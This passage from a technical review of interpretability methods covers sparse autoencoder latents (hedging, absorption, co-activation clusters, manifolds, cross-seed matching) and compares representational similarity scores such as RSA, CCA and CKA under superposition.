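The most obvious remedy for hedging is to widen the SAE. This worked in the toy models and lowered the hedging degree in Gemma-2-2B, but it increases absorption, and nobody knows how many latents would be enough.

For Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin and colleagues suggest balancing hedging against absorption. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder vector and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight on the inner group's loss could make the two errors cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. A single weight doesn't always work, because different features can need different weights.

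Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested groups of latents, ranging in size from 128 to 32,768. They set the weight of each group's loss to a fixed multiple of the next larger group's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, on predicting labelled properties, and on a measure of how often one feature splits across several latents. It also kept absorption low. SCR scores were better with higher multiples, a disagreement they could not fully explain. Given the audit, neither TPP nor SCR is good evidence, so the case for the weighting depends on the other measures.

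Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, adds a penalty to the training of an ordinary SAE. A second, much smaller SAE learns to rebuild the first one's decoder directions from a limited set of shared directions. The first SAE pays a penalty for every direction that is easy to rebuild in this way, as a mixture of common components should be. The penalty for latent i is

exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where dᵢ is its decoder direction, d̂ᵢ is the small SAE's reconstruction, and σ sets how close a reconstruction must be to count.

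Levinson tested nine settings on GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, and chose one mainly by how much it reduced the average absolute phi between latents.

| | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute phi | 0.00227 | 7.5% lower |
| Interpretability score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the language model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

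The interpretability score measures how well another language model can use a description of a latent to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gain was statistically clear, but only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE. In one example, a latent for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too".

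Levinson used phi to choose the setting, so the interpretability score is better evidence. A lower phi is also not necessarily an improvement, because latents that correctly represent correlated features should fire together. Full absorption would lower the absolute phi between parent and child from 0.40 to 0.11 while making both latents worse.

The three settings with the strongest penalty were counterproductive, raising the average phi by 2.6–3.8% and the reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson suggests that they forced directions apart even where the overlap reflected real structure in the data. On the larger model Gemma 2 9B, the setting chosen for GPT-2 raised the interpretability score by 8.6% and the reconstruction error by 8.2%. However, its effects on phi were small and mixed, and the SAEs had not finished training.

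## Which sparse autoencoder latents fire together

An SAE for a language model can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to study one by one. Researchers therefore group latents by co-activation, since latents that fire on the same text may concern the same subject or be parts of one feature. Hedging and absorption complicate this grouping because they change both when latents fire and what their directions are.

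### Clusters of latents that fire in the same documents

To make a co-activation map, a researcher runs text through the model, records which latents fire in each stretch of text, and counts how often each pair fires in the same stretch. A score such as phi converts each count into an affinity, a measure of how strongly the two latents are linked. A clustering algorithm then divides the latents into groups so that most strong links fall within a group. Because the grouping doesn't use the decoder directions, the researcher can then test whether latents in the same group also point in similar directions.

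Li and colleagues measured which latents fire together in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 were active per token. They took at most four blocks of 256 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in The Pile, a large collection of text and code. They computed affinities between latents with five scores, including Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient.

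To find out what each cluster of latents responded to, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which cluster had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text. When they divided the latents into two clusters, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. The code and mathematics cluster appeared with all five scores. With three clusters, the English one split into a cluster for short messages and dialogue, such as chats and parliamentary proceedings, and a cluster mainly for scientific papers.

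To compare the co-activation clusters with the geometry of the decoder directions, they grouped the latents again by the cosines between those directions. They used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the two groupings agreed. It averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. They also trained a classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's co-activation cluster from its decoder direction, and tested it on the rest. When they measured co-activation with the phi coefficient, which gave the closest match, the agreement between groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than when they randomly shuffled the cosine-based labels. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than when random directions replaced the trained ones.

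These tests show that co-activation and direction are related, but not that the relation is strong. For example, two groupings might each split 16,384 latents into equal halves and agree on 64% of them, when chance would give 50%. Their adjusted mutual information would be only about 0.06. But the standard deviation under chance would be about 0.00006, so the result would still be some 950 standard deviations above chance.

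The tests also do not show whether the match comes from the language model or from the SAE. The model may store co-occurring features along similar directions, as the bag-of-words autoencoder did, or the SAE may have mixed correlated features through hedging. If two features have perpendicular directions and each latent contains 0.1 of the other's feature, the latents' directions have a cosine of 0.2, whereas random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Hedging is a serious possibility here because an L0 of 41 is far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for this model.

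Simulated data could separate the two explanations. A researcher would generate activations from features that occur together as realistically as possible but have random directions, train an SAE on them with the same width and L0, and repeat the clustering. Any match with the geometry would then come from the SAE. A simpler check would be to repeat the analysis on an SAE with a higher L0. The match should weaken if hedging caused it and remain if it comes from the model. Li and colleagues used a public SAE for the same layer with an L0 of 176 in another analysis, so this check would not require training a new one. They say they have not explained why the structure forms.

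### Combinations of latents and ambiguous words

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom mapped latents that fire on the same token, which gives much smaller groups than mapping latents that fire in the same document. They studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and GPT-2 small, linking pairs of latents by Jaccard similarity and then removing weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links.

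In some of the remaining groups, latents combined in predictable ways. One group in layer 12 of Gemma fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. It has a latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fire on "most of". The "some of" latent is the stronger of the two on "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger on "almost all of".

A latent's role in a group can differ from what it seems to detect on its own. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, seven latents each fire on one day of the week. An eighth fires together with the other day latents when the token has no space before it, so the pair encodes both the day and the missing space. On its own, the eighth latent looks like a second detector for "Tuesday".

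Other groups seem to reflect ambiguity. One group in layer 8 of GPT-2 small separates uses of "how", such as degree ("how difficult this issue is") and questions ("How did you guys meet?"). On "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, latents for both uses fire. Clarke and colleagues suggest that co-activation could measure a model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. However, an SAE may activate two latents whenever an activation vector lies between their directions, whatever the reason. A better test would ablate one latent and check whether the model continues the text according to the other reading.

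Clarke and colleagues also compared SAEs for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 49,152 latents. Latents in wider SAEs fired together less often and formed smaller groups. Much of the drop in firing together comes from having more latents. If 30 latents fire per token in both the narrowest and the widest SAE, the average pair fires together about 4,100 times less often in the widest. But pairs that fired together more often than their individual frequencies predict also became less common. This could be due to less hedging or to more absorption, which stops a parent's latent from firing with its child's.

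Absorption may also explain why a group of latents for number words in Gemma did not include the latent for "one". That latent's direction was the closest of all to a probe for number words, but it rarely fired with the others.

### Latents that tile a curve

Several latents can also each represent part of one multidimensional feature, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. Suppose a circular feature is present on 1% of inputs, with all angles equally likely. Because an SAE's coefficients cannot be negative, it can represent the circle's plane with four latents that point right, left, up and down. It can also place 24 latents around the circle, each firing alone on a 15-degree arc.

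| Pair of latents | Cosine | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Four latents, perpendicular pair | 0 | 0.50 |
| Four latents, opposite pair | −1 | −0.005 |
| 24 latents, neighbouring pair | 0.97 | −0.0004 |

The phi coefficient would group only the four latents and cosine similarity only the 24, so neither is a reliable way to find the pieces of such a feature.

Using 24 latents instead of four to represent a circle of radius 1 lowers the L1 penalty on activity. With four latents, two are active at almost every angle, and their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With 24, the total is about 1, and the average squared error is 0.006. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, it falls by 0.027, which is more than the error rises.

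Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examined whether this could stop large SAEs from finding rare features. (A manifold here is a curve or surface on which a feature's values lie.) In their experiments, SAEs kept reducing their loss on a circle by adding dozens of latents. They then modelled an SAE as dividing N latents among features. Feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving it nᵢ latents reduces the loss on it to nᵢ^−β. At the best division, an extra latent helps every feature equally, which gives

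nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents, and that number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, ten times as many latents cover only 6.8 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents covered just 3 million features.

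Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for real models, so they leave open whether this happens in practice. More encouragingly, they found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, SAEs did not tile the shape and extra latents soon stopped helping.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such tiling in Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's space, like the four latents above. In shattering, different latents cover different regions and rarely fire together, like the 24. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions fire at once. The SAEs they trained mostly showed dilution, and reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar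 years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to the decade.

Co-activation alone cannot identify these groups, because latents also fire together when separate features occur in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to the firing patterns. With sᵢ equal to 1 when latent i fires and −1 when it does not, the model gives each pattern a probability

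p(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ )

The constant hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the association between latents i and j given all the others, much as partial correlation does for continuous values. Latents that together capture a manifold should have positive couplings, while latents that shatter one should have negative couplings, so strong couplings of either sign can reveal a group of related latents.

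Couplings were compared with four other scores on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when another does) separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. Nine latents are too few to establish which score is generally best. A strong coupling also does not always mean that two latents belong to the same feature, because separate features that directly predict each other in the data can also be strongly coupled.

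If the strengths of latents change in an orderly way as a property such as the year varies, that is better evidence that they belong to one manifold. An intervention can then test whether the model uses that order. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

### Dense latents in opposite pairs

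Most SAE latents fire rarely, but some fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that these dense latents tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. They scored each pair of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of the two encoder vectors by that of the two decoder vectors, so an exactly opposite pair scores 1. For most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens, the highest score with any other latent was above 0.9.

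The two latents in an opposite pair represent the same dimension. If a feature takes positive and negative values, an SAE whose coefficients cannot be negative needs one latent for each sign. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that the best SAE for a single dimension has one latent when the values are sparse and two opposite latents when they are dense. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative coefficients. Unlike rare latents, paired latents fire often enough for the phi coefficient to detect that they exclude each other.

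Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents are an artefact of SAE training. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. Dense signals therefore exist in the model's activations, although the SAE splits each one into two latents.

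Some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. Others appear to track the current topic, so what they represent varies between texts. One pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

### Co-active modules and the model's answers

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of co-active latents affect what a model does. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that asked for a fact, such as the capital of China, after three examples about other countries. In each layer, they kept the five strongest SAE latents at every token, then linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a Pearson correlation above 0.9. They discarded latents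 that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module.

This test of co-activation is easy to pass. If two latents each fire only on the token "China" in the measured text, their correlation is 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts. Latents in neighbouring layers may also fire together because the residual stream carries the same information forward. The evidence that these modules matter comes from the interventions.

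Deng and colleagues set the latents in one module to zero and amplified those in another. For example, they replaced the module for China with the one for Nigeria to change the concept, and the module for capitals with the one for languages to change the relation. They counted an intervention as successful if the model gave the correct answer to the altered question.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
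|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Facts about countries, one latent per module | 83% | 83% | 75% |

One prompt asked for China's currency. Replacing both the country and the relation led the model to give "Abuja", the capital of Nigeria, a probability of 70%. Steering failed every time for some relations, such as antonyms. Deng and colleagues point out that a verb can have many antonyms, so there was no single set of words to promote.

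The last row of the table shows that whole modules worked better than the single latent with the largest effect. But a module contains more latents in more layers, which might help however they are chosen. A fairer comparison would use groups of the same size chosen without regard to co-activation. Deng and colleagues also selected modules by hand, partly based on the effects of ablating them, and tuned the steering strength. The study covered only 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs.

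Ablating the country modules had few side effects. It left accuracy at 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and at 93% on translation. Ablating the verb modules lowered accuracy more, to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

### Matching latents between autoencoders

If a group of latents reflects structure in the language model, a second SAE trained from a different random seed should contain a similar group. Researchers usually check this by matching latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either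 in nearly all of them or in almost none.

The unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more of them responded to word fragments. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Stability may also depend on the SAE's width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in an SAE trained with another seed fell from 91.8% at 512 latents to 54.5% at 32,768, although the wider SAEs also had more active latents per input.

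Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different seeds span similar subspaces, even though the individual latents differ. They suggest that the SAEs divide the same region in different ways, as two SAEs would if they tiled a circle from different starting points. But these subspaces have an effective size of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even random subspaces of that size would overlap substantially.

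Latents with similar directions also do not always have similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) compared the effects of ablating a latent and ablating its match in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in the output was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed.

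The controls were much stricter than shuffled labels alone. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Only one of several thousand passed when the second SAE was trained on normally distributed vectors with the same covariance matrix as the activations. This last control would also suit co-activation maps, because it preserves how the units vary together but removes any sparse features.

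Karl Li could predict most outcomes without running the later layers. The squared difference between what two latents add to the activations, relative to the first latent's squared contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of their coefficients over all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Predicting that a pair passes when this number is at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. Even with the best possible r, the number cannot fall below 1 − (cρ)², so passing requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair of latents with a cosine of 0.7, which Gerasimov and colleagues would count as a match, scores at least 0.51 even if both always fire together.

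One-to-one matching also fails when one SAE splits a latent into several, so *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* allows partial matches. It weights each latent by its share of its SAE's total activation energy, which is the sum of the latents' average squared coefficients. It then distributes each latent's weight over the other SAE's latents, sending as much as possible to those that fire on the same inputs with similar strengths. For example, if two latents with the same direction divide a third latent's inputs between them and account for 80% and 20% of its energy, they receive 80% and 20% of its weight.

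Such matches can be asymmetric. In SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the weight the second received. The rest came from other latents in the first SAE, so calling the two latents the same feature would hide a considerable difference.

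The method also shows which latents account for the mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds. In three small language models, the highest-energy latents, which together held half of the total energy, accounted for 16–29% of the mismatch, while the lowest-energy latents, which held a tenth, accounted for 28–40%. Clusters of weak or rare latents therefore most need checking against a second SAE.

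## Comparing whole representations with RSA, CCA and CKA

Matching latents requires a sparse autoencoder for each network, and the result depends partly on those autoencoders. Researchers more often compare the activations directly. They run two networks on the same inputs and compute a representational similarity score, a single number for how alike two layers are. Such scores help to show whether two training runs learned similar things, or which layer of a deep network corresponds to which layer of a shallow one. But the scores depend on how the features correlate and how their directions overlap, as well as on which features the networks share, so two networks with exactly the same features can score well below 1.

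### Why matching units fails

Unit 5 of one network has no particular relation to unit 5 of another, because training starts from random weights and the order of the units is arbitrary. A researcher can match the units by correlating every unit of one network with every unit of the other and choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation. This works if the same features correspond to single units in both networks, but often they do not.

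Suppose one network has a unit for each of two independent features of equal variance, and another stores them rotated by 45 degrees, as (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Every unit in one network then correlates at 0.71 in absolute value with both units in the other, so every pairing gives the same result. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give the general rule in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If one network has a unit for each feature and the units of the other mix n features equally, matched units correlate at 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features.

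### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had a similar problem, because the units of a computer model have no obvious counterparts among the channels of a brain recording. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a solution in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Two systems may have no units in common, but they can receive the same inputs, so one can compare how each system relates those inputs to each other. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, has three steps:

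1. Record both systems' activation vectors for the same N inputs.
2. Within each system, compute the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, such as the distance between their activation vectors. This gives N(N − 1)/2 numbers per system.
3. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

In the last step, researchers often use the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses it to compare two kinds of brain recording and the layers of an image network on 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that the table of dissimilarities captures which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises.

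Two networks with the same features can still emphasise different distinctions. For example, four texts could cover every combination of two features, being in French and mentioning Paris. Network A stores these features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network B stores them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Pair of texts | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, both | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| French only, Paris only | 1.41 | 0.89 |
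| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances is 0, and the Pearson correlation is 0.53. Yet the corrected readouts h₁ − 0.75h₂ and 1.25h₂ recover both features exactly from B, so the two networks contain the same information. A real comparison would need far more than four inputs, and the score depends on the inputs and the measure of distance. With many inputs and independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, the Pearson correlation between the squared distances would be about 0.86.

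### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how well linear readouts of one network can match linear readouts of the other. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's average. Let Y be the same table for the other network. CCA finds weight vectors a and b that make the correlation between the readouts Xa and Yb as high as possible, and this correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the next best pair, with each new readout uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network, and continues until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. The score is the average of the correlations ρᵢ or of their squares.

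The same numbers come from whitening both networks. With Σ_X and Σ_Y for the covariance matrices of the units within each network, and Σ_XY for the covariances between them, the canonical correlations are the singular values of

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2)

In the four-text example, whitening removes the effect of the overlap between directions. Both features can be read exactly from both networks, so both correlations are 1 and the CCA score is 1.

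Whitening also gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the largest principal component. Two variants of CCA are meant to limit this. SVCCA (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each network's activations to the principal components that account for 99% of their variance, then applies CCA. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same regression task from different random weights. The most active units of the two networks looked quite different, but the leading SVCCA directions were nearly identical apart from their signs. Keeping only the top 25 directions of a 512-unit layer hardly lowered an image classifier's accuracy.

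The other variant is projection-weighted CCA, which Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, introduced. It keeps all the correlations but weights each by how strongly its readout overlaps with the original units' activations:

Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |(Xaᵢ)·xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the column of X for unit j. The weights come from only one of the networks, so swapping the networks can change the score.

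### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what has become one of the most widely used scores, centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Like RSA, it compares relations between inputs. Its linear version uses XXᵀ, the Gram matrix of the inputs, which lists the inner product of every pair of centred activation vectors. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

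CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The second form links the score to correlations between units. Apart from a factor of N − 1, YᵀX lists the covariance of every unit in one network with every unit in the other. Comparing the two tables of inputs is therefore equivalent to adding up squared covariances over all pairs of units, so nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which.

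If the features are independent and have variance 1, the score depends only on the Gram matrices of the feature directions, G = WᵀW. In the four-text example, the rows of this matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for network A, and (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) for network B. The sum of the products of matching entries is 2, and the sums of squares are 2 and 2.72, so

CKA = 2 / √(2 × 2.72) ≈ 0.86

(The features in the four texts have variances below 1, but the variances are equal, so they cancel.)

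When features correlate, their covariance matrix C also enters the formula. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

CKA = tr(G_A C G_B C) / √( tr(G_A C G_A C) × tr(G_B C G_B C) )

If the two features correlate at 0.5, the same two networks score 0.97. Testing the networks on texts where French and Paris occur together more often would therefore make them look more similar, even though neither network had changed.

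### Why the largest components dominate

The matrices XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If XᵀXv = λv, multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv), so λ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ too. Since XᵀX is N − 1 times the covariance matrix of the units, the eigenvalues of the inputs' Gram matrix, XXᵀ, are N − 1 times the variances along the principal components.

Let λᵢ and μⱼ be the eigenvalues for the two networks, and let uᵢ and vⱼ be the matching eigenvectors of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which describe how each component varies across the inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that

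CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √( Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ² )

while the average squared canonical correlation is Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² divided by the number of dimensions of the smaller layer. Both scores add up the agreement between components, but CCA counts all components equally and CKA weights each pair by the product of their variances.

Correlated features make this weighting very uneven. Suppose a network has 100 features of variance 1 along perpendicular directions, and every pair of features correlates at 0.5. The component in which all the features rise and fall together has a variance of 50.5, and the other 99 components have a variance of 0.5 each. The table compares this network with a second one whose components have the same variances, but only some of which match components of the first. The remaining components of the two networks are uncorrelated with each other.

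| Components on which the networks agree | Average squared canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| The largest one | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The other 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The 99 small components hold half of the total variance and nearly all of what distinguishes one feature from another. Yet two networks can have a CKA of 0.99 even if their small components are completely different. For example, if the large component tracked only the general topic of a text, two networks could score close to 1 because both represented the topic.

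This also happens in trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained from different random initial weights, and found that the shared part of their representations lay mostly along the largest components. In the layer just before the output, this shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Neighbour scores ignore most distances and ask only which inputs are close together. For each input i, one lists its k nearest neighbours in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and calculates the share that appears in both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it, is the average over all inputs:

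(1/N) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Some researchers use the Jaccard similarity of the two lists instead, which gives lower values. If two lists of ten share five inputs, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

In the four-text example with k = 2, the text with neither feature and the text with both features each have the same two neighbours in networks A and B. The French-only text has those two texts as its neighbours in network A, but its nearest neighbour in network B is the Paris-only text, so it keeps only one of its two neighbours. The Paris-only text also keeps only one, so the score is 0.75.

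A change too small to alter any list of neighbours does not affect the score, but swapping an input's tenth and eleventh neighbours can affect it when k is 10. Exact distances beyond the kth neighbour never matter, so a network could move whole clusters of inputs further apart without lowering its neighbour score, although its CKA could change considerably.

### What each score treats as the same

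Every similarity score ignores some differences between networks, and researchers choose a score partly by which differences they want to ignore. The scores in the table all stay the same if one reorders the units, multiplies all activations by the same positive number, or adds the same vector to the activations for every input. They differ in whether rotations and other invertible linear maps change them.

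| Score | Does a rotation change it? | Can another invertible linear map change it? | Four-text example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one-to-one matching of units | Yes | Yes | 0.93 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation | No | Yes | 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours with Euclidean distances | No | Yes | 0.75 |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | 0.86 |
| SVCCA | No | Yes, if it changes which components remain | 1 |
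| Variance explained by linear regression | No | Only if applied to the network being predicted | 1 |
| CCA | No | No | 1 |

The transformations that leave a score unchanged can depend on how the score is computed. RSA often measures dissimilarity as one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. This correlation subtracts each vector's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average and therefore the score. Adding a constant vector to the activations can change neighbour scores based on cosine similarity. In Cain's experiment with a digit classifier, such a score would have been about 0.8 even though the predictions stayed the same.

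Raghu and colleagues chose CCA because the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, so two representations that differ only by such a map are arguably the same.

Kornblith and colleagues object that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps discards too much information. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activation vectors are linearly independent, an invertible map can turn its activations into those of any other such layer. The score must then be the same for all such layers, whatever the networks have learned. (Too few inputs can inflate other scores as well.) They add that gradient descent learns faster along directions of high variance, so a linear map can change what a network learns next even if it leaves the current output unchanged. Networks trained from different random weights also have similar large components, but scores like CCA treat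 large and small components alike.

CCA suits a researcher who asks what a linear probe could read from each layer, because the amount of variance along a direction doesn't limit an ideal probe. CKA suits one who asks whether the same features have the most variance in both networks. Even ignoring rotations can be a mistake when a network's axes have meaning. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give the example of word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". They also warn against applying these scores to a classifier's outputs, because a score that ignores the order of the units would rate two classifiers as identical even if one swapped the labels "cat" and "dog".

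### Finding the corresponding layer

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was in the same position.

| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6% |
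| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its denominator | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would be right about one time in ten. CKA was clearly the most accurate score on these networks, but in transformers, where all layers have the same width, every score did much better than guessing, and the average squared canonical correlation did slightly better than most. The test also assumes that layers in the same position have the same function. A score can distinguish layers using only a few large components, so doing well on the test does not show that the score measures how many features two layers share.

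Comparing layers within one network can also reveal wasted depth. When Kornblith and colleagues made a classifier eight times as deep, CKA indicated that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. They checked this by fitting a linear classifier to each layer. The classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, so the later layers were adding little. Klabunde and colleagues recommend comparing representations with behaviour in this way, because two networks can produce the same outputs from very different representations.

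### How superposition lowers the scores

The four-text example has as many units as features. With more features than units, no linear map can correct for all the overlap, and the scores can fall much further. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* calculates how far they fall, assuming independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. Given enough inputs, linear CKA equals the cosine between the two Gram matrices of the feature directions, as in the example. RSA gives the same value if it compares inputs with inner products and the tables with a Pearson correlation.

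Suppose two networks with m units each store the same d features along independent random directions. For normally distributed weights, the expected product of the two Gram matrices is m²d, and the expected sum of squares of each is md(m + d + 1). The score is therefore about

m²d / ( md(m + d + 1) ) = m / (m + d + 1)

With 1,000 features and 100 units, this is 0.09. Linear regression also scores only about 0.1, because in 1,000 dimensions a random 100-dimensional subspace captures on average a tenth of the variance of another. So two networks with identical features look almost unrelated under all three scores.

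The features can still be recovered if few are active at once. According to compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of units required grows roughly as k ln(d/k), where k is the number of active features. For 8 active features out of 1,000, this comes to 39 units, although the true requirement could differ by a constant factor. With 39 units, the expected CKA is only 0.04.

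Superposition can make two networks that share fewer features score higher than two that share more. Suppose two networks have m units and 1,000 features each, share a fraction s of those features, and again use random directions. The expected score is then about s × m/(m + 1,001). Two networks with 100 units and all their features in common score 0.09, while two networks with 200 units that share only 70% of their features score 0.12. Simulations in the paper show the same reversal. The effect could also partly explain Morcos's finding that wider networks look more alike, since wider networks have to compress their features less.

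Random directions are close to a worst case. Stevinson and colleagues found that strong correlations in the data can lead networks to nearly the same arrangement of features, and such networks should lose less similarity to superposition. The paper acknowledges that its formulas leave out correlated features, and suggests without testing it that neighbour scores may be less affected than CKA.

### Comparing recovered features instead

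If superposition lowers the scores, comparing features recovered by sparse autoencoders should raise them. The same paper tested this with 1,024 artificial features, of which 32 or 64 were active on each input. Two small networks learned to compress and then recover these features. Regression from one network's activations to the other's explained less variance as the number of units fell. Regression from one network's recovered features to the other's activations explained nearly all the variance until there were too few units to recover the features. This is expected because the other network's activations are a linear function of the true features.

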